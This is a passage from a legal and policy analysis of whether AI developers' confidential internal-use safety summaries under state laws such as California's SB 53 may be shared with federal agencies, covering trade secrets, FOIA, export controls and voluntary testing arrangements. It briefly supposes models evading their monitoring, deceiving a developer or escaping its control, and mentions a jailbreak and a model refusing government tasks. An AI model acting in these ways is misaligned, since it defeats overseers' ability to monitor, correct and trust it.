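People defend the secrecy of internal-use summaries on three grounds. The summaries may contain trade secrets, they could help an attacker, and developers may write more frankly for a small audience. California's official reason is closest to the second, since the legislative finding that justifies its public-records exemption mentions public safety and emergency response but not trade secrets or candor. All three are good reasons not to publish a summary, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a federal agency that would also keep it secret.

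### Which findings are trade secrets

Information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is commercially valuable because competitors don't have it. Much of what an AI company knows could qualify. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability. But general statements are harder to protect than technical details. *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that a competitor can copy a detailed manufacturing process but usually learns little from an outline of it.

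Information can also hurt a company without being a trade secret. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an edge over competitors. If publication reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the maker loses profits, but the government has not taken a trade secret. The same reasoning should apply to a finding that an AI model is dangerous.

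| What a summary might contain | Plausible trade secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores of an unreleased model | Often, until release | Competitors would learn what is achievable and how far ahead the company is. The claim ends when the company publishes similar scores. |
| Scale of internal use | Sometimes | The computing power given to each project could reveal strategy. The number of employees with access reveals little. |
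| Weaknesses in safeguards | Usually not | They help attackers more than competitors, although a detailed account of why a new defense failed could save a competitor some work. |
| Results on automating AI research | Often | Any competitor would like to know which methods work and how much time they save. |

A developer might claim that its finding that a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent is a trade secret, because it is a capability result. But no company sells that ability, and the details, though dangerous, would be of little commercial value to a competitor. Federal chemists would want to know which steps the model got right and where it made mistakes. The passages a federal reader most needs may therefore be the ones with the weakest trade-secret claim.

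### Redactions and exaggerated claims

Developers can redact something from a published document without first proving that it is a trade secret. They must justify the redaction, but only as far as they can without revealing what they removed. SB 53 has no procedure for the state to review and reject redactions.

Writing before the bills became law, Hattingh warned that companies would redact anything that was arguably a trade secret, because usually only a court can decide whether it is one. California adopted neither of his two proposals, which were to let the attorney general contest redactions and to bar trade-secret redactions of anything the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks.

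*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry's trade association CCIA, argues that exempting trade secrets, cybersecurity information and other confidential material from disclosure would be better than making developers justify redactions. But a company could then leave out whatever it considered confidential, and readers might not know that anything was missing. *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a guide from ZwillGen, a law firm that advises companies, warns developers that excessive redaction could undercut their disclosures.

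Drug price reporting in Oregon suggests that companies claim trade secrets freely when nobody challenges them. The state requires drug makers to explain large price increases to an agency, which publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. The agency had not published any of the claimed secrets. Companies therefore had little reason to limit their claims, though many of the claims may have been valid.

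Developers have no right to redact the internal-use summaries, but they may not need one, because they write the summaries themselves. A redaction leaves a visible gap and comes with an explanation, but if a developer leaves a finding out of a summary, the state may never know.

Developers also have reason to write less when a summary could reveal another company's secrets. An outside firm that tests a model may own its testing method and have a nondisclosure agreement with the developer. Martinez (2025) notes that such agreements usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but probably not those it leaves to the developer's discretion. SB 53 requires a summary but doesn't specify how detailed it must be, so a cautious developer could treat everything beyond the minimum as discretionary and leave it out.

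### Why a promise of secrecy has constitutional weight

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and this applies to states as well. In its 1984 decision, the U.S. Supreme Court squarely held for the first time that a trade secret can be property of this kind. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data in order to sell pesticides. Congress had changed the rules on such data twice, and the Court treated each period differently:

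- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not address disclosure. Monsanto had no express promise of secrecy, so disclosing this data would not be a taking.
- From then until September 30, 1978, the law promised that the EPA would not publish data that both it and the company considered trade secrets, or use that data to assess a competitor's application. Breaking this promise would be a taking if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation.
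- From October 1, 1978, the law told companies in advance how the EPA could use and disclose their data. Monsanto submitted data knowing those terms, so the EPA could follow them without taking its property.

A general federal law against leaking trade secrets was in force before 1972, but the Court did not treat it as a promise of confidentiality to Monsanto.

Even when the government breaks a promise of confidentiality, the company can normally get compensation but cannot stop the disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court explained that courts will not block a legally authorized taking for public use if the owner can sue for compensation afterward. This rule would not help Cal OES if SB 53 bars sharing, because the transfer would then be unauthorized.

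A developer might claim that a state took its property by sending a summary to federal chemists who will keep it secret. The developer would first have to show that it reasonably expected the state not to share the summary. That would be very difficult in New York, because the state's law explicitly allows sharing with other governmental entities. After 1978, the pesticide law similarly allowed the EPA to reveal product formulas to any federal agency it consulted.

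In California, the developer could point to the word "confidentially," the need-to-know rule, and the omission of the summaries from the sharing clause. These give the developer a respectable argument, but none is an express promise that the state won't consult another government. The developer would have a much stronger case if the state published the summary.

The developer would also have to show that it lost something. A trade secret stops being property when its owner reveals it to people who have no duty to protect it, and it loses its value when competitors can use it. Neither happens if the chemists keep the summary confidential, so a court would have little or nothing to compensate.

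The federal agency would still have to be careful about how it used the information. The Court held that using Monsanto's data to assess a competitor's application could be a taking even if the EPA never published the data. If a federal agency learned about a new safeguard from one developer's summary and taught it to other developers, the first developer might have a takings claim.

If California amended its law to allow sharing, developers would be on notice that any summary they filed afterward could be shared. They could still argue that the old terms protected the summaries they filed between January 2026 and the amendment, just as the 1972 promise continued to protect Monsanto's older data.

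Developers' one good argument for distinguishing the Monsanto case is that Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell a product, whereas the state AI laws demand summaries under threat of a fine. A state can reply that companies choose to do business there, and Hattingh thinks California can make the same argument for its training-data law. This reply is less convincing when the summary covers a model the company has not offered to anyone.

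Lower courts disagree about how much protection companies can expect. In 2002, the First Circuit struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. As Hattingh recounts, the court found that Philip Morris could expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed it, even without an express promise. Frontier AI is too new to have a similar tradition of secrecy.

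In 2025, however, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument of PhRMA, the drug makers' trade group, that Oregon would take property whenever it published a trade secret in the public interest. A company could still sue over a particular disclosure. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California.

PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called PhRMA v. O'Day. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) argues that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would keep drug makers from ever bringing a takings claim over their trade secrets. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect their trade secrets to stay secret.

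On June 22, 2026, the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does for only about a dozen petitions each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*). A win for PhRMA would make it riskier for states to publish trade secrets, but it would do much less to stop confidential sharing, which does not give competitors the information.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

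A lawsuit over another California law is testing how these arguments apply to AI companies. AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. The summary must describe the sources and purpose of the data and disclose whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since the start of 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets.

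Elon Musk's xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, over the state's training data disclosure law. It argued that the law takes its property, violates its freedom of speech and is too vague. It described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it complained that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how companies like xAI develop and train their models.

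In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI's case continues. The judge accepted that xAI faced a real enough threat of enforcement to sue, but found its description of its trade secrets too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* observes that this leaves xAI to explain why it could not do the same without revealing its secrets.

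xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where several public-interest groups supported California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the required summary to an ingredient label. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) described a brief by the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, which argued that transparency laws can break up companies' "information monopolies." CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objected that xAI was claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets. However, a company's selection of data can be a trade secret even if it does not own the underlying material.

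*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case at a hearing on November 18, 2026. They had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

If California wins, developers will find it hard to argue that sending a confidential summary to another agency takes their property. If xAI wins, states can still argue that internal-use summaries never reach the public. Hattingh doubts that xAI will succeed on its trade-secret claims but acknowledges that giving the information to regulators might satisfy some of the public interest that AB 2013 serves. Because of the ruling on abstractness, a developer that objected to sharing a summary would probably have to identify which passages contained trade secrets and explain how sharing them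 would cause it to lose its advantage over competitors.

### The risk of leaks

A thief could use a summary to learn which unreleased model is worth stealing, and a dishonest employee could use it to learn which kinds of monitoring don't work. Every office that receives a copy adds people who could reveal it and computers that someone could hack. Suppose that the developer and three state offices each have an independent 2 percent chance of leaking a summary in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 8 percent, and giving a copy to a federal agency with the same 2 percent risk would raise it to almost 10 percent. In practice, some offices are much more careful than others, and one careless office could create more risk than several careful ones.

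The risk of sharing a summary depends more on which office receives it, and how many people there can open it, than on whether the office is state or federal. New York's office is still hiring its first staff, and state offices generally have less experience with weapons secrets than the federal agencies that routinely handle them. Those agencies have classified networks and staff with security clearances, but they are also attractive targets for foreign spies, and a document sent to a large department can reach many people.

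The risk of leaks is a strong argument against automatically sending every summary to the federal government. It is a much weaker argument against sending one summary to a few specialists when state employees cannot judge the danger themselves. California lets officials send incident reports to the federal government once they have considered the security risks, and an incident report can describe the same weaknesses as a summary. It is hard to see why the risk of leaks would justify a ban on sharing summaries but not incident reports.

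### Whether secrecy makes developers franker

The employees who assess a model may want to write plainly that its monitoring failed. The company's lawyers will think about who else could read that sentence, and they may prefer a vaguer one if the summary could go to the federal government, which might regulate the company, sue it or decide whether to buy its products.

If the summaries were public, companies would have room to make them vaguer. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. But a statement can be vague without being false, so the state depends partly on the company's willingness to be open.

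This makes the candor argument plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because the summaries are secret. California's rule may also add little candor, because the state's attorney general can already sue a developer over a false or inadequate summary. That gives company lawyers reason to be careful even if no federal official ever reads it.

New York's law will further weaken the argument starting in January 2027, when developers begin filing with an office that may share their summaries. They will probably use much the same text in all three states, because writing three versions takes more work and differences could raise awkward questions. If so, they will write with New York's possible readers in mind, and California's stricter rule will do little to make them more candid.

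Candor is also useful only if the reader understands what the developer has admitted. A frank account of a model's help with a nerve agent might be less useful to an office with no chemist than a more guarded account would be to an office with several. The government could therefore end up better informed even if sharing makes developers somewhat less open.

### What secrecy costs

Because the summaries are secret, independent researchers cannot check them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report on which SB 53 drew, found "systemic opacity" in important areas of the AI industry. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, including ways to independently verify companies' safety claims. The state mostly has to trust what developers write in the summaries, because Cal OES does not have to review them and nobody outside the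 company has to repeat the tests.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 as "vague" on accountability, partly because it requires no independent audit. The analysis also says the law provides only "disclosure of intentions." That description doesn't fit the internal-use summaries, which cover assessments that companies have carried out. But the criticism about audits is sound, and the Illinois audits will only partly address it.

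Developers might object that outside checks would be burdensome and expose their secrets. The burden may be modest for companies that already assess their models carefully. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quoted Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that the companies covered by SB 53 were "basically already doing these things." The article also reported that companies were struggling with how to protect their trade secrets under the law. A confidential check by a few government specialists would address much of that concern, because competitors would not see the summary.

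Secrecy also prevents others from acting on a warning. Suppose a developer finds that its model can evade a monitoring method that several other companies also use. If only the developer and Cal OES know, the other companies will keep relying on the method, and operators of computer systems that such a model could attack will have no reason to prepare. Publishing the finding could alert attackers before anyone had fixed the problem. The developer could warn the others privately, but it might hesitate to help its competitors or admit a failure. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to warn them, and the agency may lack the expertise to realize that it should.

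## What happens to a summary in federal hands

A state can exempt a summary from its own public-records law, but not from the federal one. Once a federal agency has a copy, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). FOIA lets agencies withhold documents that another statute keeps secret, but that statute must be federal. A journalist who could not get the nerve-agent summary from Cal OES could therefore ask the chemists' agency, which would need grounds in federal law to refuse.

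To keep its own exemption, California needs a recipient to promise confidentiality, but a federal agency can honor that promise only as far as FOIA allows.

### The exemption for business information

FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information from a "person" outside the federal government. The protection for trade secrets won't do much to keep a summary confidential. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, defines a trade secret narrowly, as something used in making a product, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. The court refused to apply the term to facts about an airbag's features and performance. A finding that a model can guide someone through making a nerve agent is also a fact about performance.

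The part about commercial information is broader. It can cover a summary that came from a state, because a state government counts as a "person" and the exemption can protect information about someone other than the sender.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. It rejected a 1974 precedent that required the government to show that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. A newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's yearly food-stamp sales. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the sales figures. Applying the 1974 test, the trial judge found the department's evidence of harm too speculative.

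This helps developers in two ways. First, a summary can be confidential even though the developer had to file it. Lower courts had protected voluntary submissions more generously than compulsory ones, but the Supreme Court saw no good reason to read "confidential" differently for the two. Second, the developer no longer has to show that a passage would be useful to competitors, which would be difficult for the nerve-agent finding.

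The Court left open whether the government must also have given some assurance of secrecy. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the opinion is compatible with an implied assurance. A developer could point to the state's promise of confidentiality, but a judge might want one from the federal agency. New York's warning that it may share summaries with other governments shouldn't defeat the claim, since the Court has recognized elsewhere that people can speak in confidence while expecting a few others to hear. The safest course is for the federal agency to promise secrecy when it receives the summary, which would also satisfy California's condition.

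The hardest requirement to meet may be that the information is commercial. Harm to a company's reputation isn't enough, and judges have disagreed about whether records of corporate compliance programs qualify. The D.C. Circuit has treated safety reports from a nuclear industry institute as commercial, which helps developers. But in 2023 it held that information must be commercial in itself, not merely have commercial consequences if released. Test results for a future product would probably qualify, but a bare statement that a model deceived its developer might not.

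To withhold the document, an agency must also foresee harm from releasing it. Federal courts in Washington, D.C., and New York look for harm to the company's business, which partly brings back the old test of competitive harm. One federal court in California has held that the loss of secrecy is enough.

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers a federal employee's restatement of what a company reported, but not the government's own analysis. If an agency's chemists wrote their own assessment of the nerve-agent instructions, the agency would need another exemption to withhold it. It could probably use the exemption for properly classified information, because the government can classify information about weapons of mass destruction. The most dangerous passages may therefore be better protected from release than an account of a company's monitoring failures.

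Agencies normally notify a company before they release information it may consider confidential. The Justice Department's regulation extends this notice to companies whose information reached the department indirectly, and many agencies have similar rules. The developer could then object and, if necessary, sue to stop the release. It would need specific evidence that it keeps the information private, such as restricted access and confidentiality agreements with staff.

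### Criminal penalties for leaks

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business information they receive at work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. An offender can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired. The act applies however the information reached the agency, so it covers a summary that a state demanded and then forwarded. Despite its name, the act also covers a company's "processes," "operations," and "style of work," which describe much of what a summary contains.

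The Trade Secrets Act makes Exemption 4 stronger. Agencies may choose to release many kinds of exempt documents, but the D.C. Circuit has held that the act forbids them to release anything Exemption 4 covers unless another law permits it. The *Argus Leader* decision broadened the exemption, so the exemption and the act may no longer cover exactly the same information, according to the Department of Justice. If no exemption applies to a passage, FOIA authorizes its release and the Trade Secrets Act does not protect it.

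The Supreme Court declined to treat the Trade Secrets Act, the general federal law against leaks, as a promise of secrecy to Monsanto. A developer can't sue for damages under the Act, but can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information in violation of it.

### Two narrower protections

Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program in 2002 to encourage companies to tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. Information in the program is exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws, and a federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison.

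The program covers only voluntary submissions, but a submission counts as voluntary if Homeland Security did not use legal power to obtain it. A developer could therefore send the department a copy of a summary that California had compelled it to write, and ask for protection. A state probably could not get the same protection by forwarding the summary itself, because the submission must include a statement that the sender is providing the information voluntarily and expects protection, and the developer may never have agreed to that. The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure. A finding that a model can shut down a water system might qualify, but the nerve-agent finding probably would not.

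The other law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers technical information about cyber threats and defenses. It exempts this information from FOIA and preserves legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy. The act treats information shared under its terms as voluntarily shared, so it should not matter that the state originally demanded the summary.

The act could also help a state that lacks clear permission to share. It allows any "non-Federal entity," including a state agency, to send a cyber threat indicator to the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law." If a summary described an unpatched software flaw that a model had found, Cal OES could argue that federal law lets it forward that description even if California law does not. The developer could reply that the act also requires recipients to respect lawful restrictions set by whoever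 shared the information. Even if Cal OES were right, the permission would not cover the parts of the summary that aren't indicators, such as a general statement that a model is good at hacking.

The act is in force until December 11, 2026. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it through short extensions. The House passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035, but a July vote to begin debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Congress has extended the act through a spending law before and could do so again. On December 5, Representative Joe Courtney predicted that temporary government funding would continue into March, Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reported. A state that wants to rely on the act should check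 that it is still in force on the day it sends anything.

### Secret but still harmful

A federal agency could keep a summary secret and still use it against the developer that wrote it or the state that sent it. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act are about disclosure, so they do little to prevent such use.

| Federal protection | Does it cover a summary that a state compelled and forwarded? | Does it limit federal use? |
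|---|---|---|
| FOIA Exemption 4 | Probably, for the commercial passages | No |
| Trade Secrets Act | Yes, for most business information | No |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Doubtful, unless the developer submits it | Yes. Use must be for security purposes or criminal investigations, and the government can't use it in civil lawsuits without consent. |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Only for technical details of cyber threats | Yes. The government can't use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, with narrow exceptions. |

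Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, gives states their own reason to worry. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers "to disclose or report information." The order threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the department identified.

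The order's stated reasons were that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups, and that some states regulate activity beyond their borders. The burden on startups is a weak objection to the summaries, because only large frontier developers have to file them. Duplication is a fairer objection, since a developer will soon have to file in three states. Critics of the order can point out that a president alone cannot cancel state laws, and that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on them.

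A summary would give the task force little it could not get from the text of the law. The task force's lawyers might still cite a long summary as evidence that the law is burdensome, or a thin one as evidence that the filings are useless. A state's lawyers could reasonably hesitate to volunteer documents to an opponent. But if federal agencies asked for the summaries and used them, the task force would find it harder to argue that they have no value.

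### The June 2026 export controls

Developers can point to what happened to Anthropic. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report on a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

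On June 12, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that the reported technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could find.

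Officials described the danger differently. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model," not from a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). The letter cited the risk of the models reaching foreign military-intelligence users, according to HEAL Security. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

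The government's worry about a model this good at hacking was reasonable, but the way it acted drew justified criticism. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, thought the response was far out of proportion to the findings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observed that private letters to individual companies leave the public uninformed about the threat. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said the law did not require one.

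On June 26, Commerce allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the license requirements, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, the department lifted the controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

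An internal-use summary could contain the same kind of information as the Amazon report. If the summary described a weakness in an unreleased model, Commerce could restrict the model before launch. Because the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, a similar order could also disrupt a developer's internal work on the model.

The choice of federal recipient therefore matters. CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models and an obvious place to send a summary, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports and was assigned to identify onerous state AI laws. When lawmakers asked Kessler who had assessed the risk in June, he pointed to CAISI. A developer could reasonably assume that what it tells CAISI may reach the officials who can restrict its model.

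### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The second dispute began with a contract, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes and Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In March 2026, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation allowed the government to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in government work, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

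In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one of the two designations was invalid and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. But on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic could influence its software because it trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. The majority also cited cases in which the model had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

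Pentagon official Emil Michael gave a simpler reason on November 20, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms prevented uses such as weapons development, so the military's suppliers could not rely on its models. That is a good reason to buy from another company. Anthropic's side argued in court that the Pentagon could simply not buy the model instead of damaging the company's reputation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

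Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was about contract terms, so on its own it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a confidential safety report. A later filing is more relevant. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. The brief shows that others can use a developer's warnings against it, although the think tank is not a federal agency and the statements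 were not in a confidential summary. A summary would contain more detailed warnings than a company normally makes in public.

### Whether the government should have the facts anyway

The obvious reply is that the federal government is responsible for national security, so it needs to know about a serious danger even if it is fighting the company or the state in court. If a model can help an untrained person make a nerve agent, it endangers people who have no part in those disputes.

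Withholding summaries also does little to protect developers from federal power. Commerce did not need a state filing to restrict Anthropic's models in June, nor did the Pentagon need one to designate the company a risk. If officials will act anyway, they should have the developer's own evidence as well as a report from another company. More information would not guarantee a better decision. Anthropic and the government had worked together on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch and still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

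This reply is convincing when a summary describes a specific danger that federal specialists can help to reduce. It is a much weaker argument for sending every summary to any agency that wants one. Chemists need the nerve-agent passage to judge the threat, but lawyers challenging SB 53 and officials deciding whether the Pentagon should buy Claude do not. Once the chemists have the document, Exemption 4 does not stop them from passing it to those lawyers and officials, and the Trade Secrets Act may not either if the transfer is for official business.

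The government would also lose information if it used summaries this way, because developers would probably put less in later summaries. A written agreement could limit how an agency uses a summary. Without such an agreement, a state can at least choose a recipient with less power over the developer. Chemists at a national weapons laboratory could probably judge the nerve-agent finding at least as well as CAISI, and they work for the Energy Department, which did not issue the June order.

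## Other ways federal authorities can learn of the same risks

The confidentiality rules in the three laws bind the state agencies. They don't stop a developer from telling federal officials what it told the state, and California and Illinois protect some employees who do so without the company's permission. If an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, federal chemists might learn of it without Cal OES. Most of these routes depend on a company or employee choosing to share the information, and developers' duties to report usually begin only after someone has been harmed.

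### Testing agreements with CAISI

On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and has renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

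CAISI can test a model before and after its public release, and developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, similar to the "helpful-only" models that companies often run in-house. Because CAISI gets the model itself and not just the company's description of it, its testers could discover the nerve-agent problem even if the developer had missed it or played it down.

However, testing a model reveals little about how a company uses it. CAISI would not learn how many employees have access to the model, whether it can launch training runs, or whether it has already evaded monitoring on the company's own computers. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) describes the reviews as covering cybersecurity, misuse and broader national security concerns. That last category might include a model escaping its developer's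 control, but this is not obvious.

The agreements are voluntary, and pre-release testing applies only if a company plans to release the model. If a company plans to keep a model in-house for six months, CAISI may have no reason to ask for it. The company could still offer the model, because the agreements also cover joint research.

### The June 2026 framework for early access

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, called for a second voluntary arrangement. Developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before their planned release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats 30 days as the maximum. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that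 the National Security Agency (NSA) runs the arrangement's classified benchmarks.

For a model being prepared for release, this could be much faster than a state summary. If the framework had existed in early 2026, a 30-day window for Claude Mythos Preview would have opened on March 8, less than two weeks after Anthropic began using the model internally and more than seven weeks before a summary would have been due under New York's current filing dates. But OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months, so a 30-day window would have left the government uninformed for the first five months.

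The order is mainly about cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as directing agencies to protect federal systems from AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. CGTN (2026) reported that the order also set up a clearinghouse through which the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA work with companies to find and fix software flaws. A developer whose model found such a flaw would know where to report it, but there is no equally obvious place to report a finding about nerve agents. A model that is dangerous in chemistry but mediocre at hacking might not count as a "covered" model.

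Nobody outside the arrangement can check, because the administration has kept the terms private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration settled the terms with leading companies at a White House meeting in early August, and that smaller developers complained about being kept uninformed. In a September 9 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the president to publish the framework. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

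Classifying the benchmarks makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which models the framework covers, whether developers must supply their own test results, and which agencies may read them. State officials need those facts to judge whether forwarding a summary would give the federal government new information.

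The order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses, preclearance or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, so a developer may not feel entirely free to decline.

### The White House accord

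On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though the White House's later statement lists SpaceX in xAI's place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection:

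- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord calls for monitoring during training as well as deployment, and it names chemical threats, so it covers an unreleased model that could help make a nerve agent. But the reports go only to the company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as morally binding.

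The companies agreed on dates at a December 3 meeting with officials. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors' work has no deadline.

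An auditor's report could eventually be better than an internal-use summary, because someone outside the company would have checked the facts. Federal officials could ask to see it at one of their meetings with the companies, but a company could refuse.

### What developers choose to disclose

Voluntary disclosure sometimes works well. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before making the announcement. CNA reported that by December 3, officials had concluded that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat."

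This is what one would want from a developer. An internal-use summary would have arrived later and might have left the finding out, because a flaw in cryptography is not itself a catastrophic risk under the state laws. It matters under those laws only if a model could help cause a disaster in one of the listed ways, such as by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

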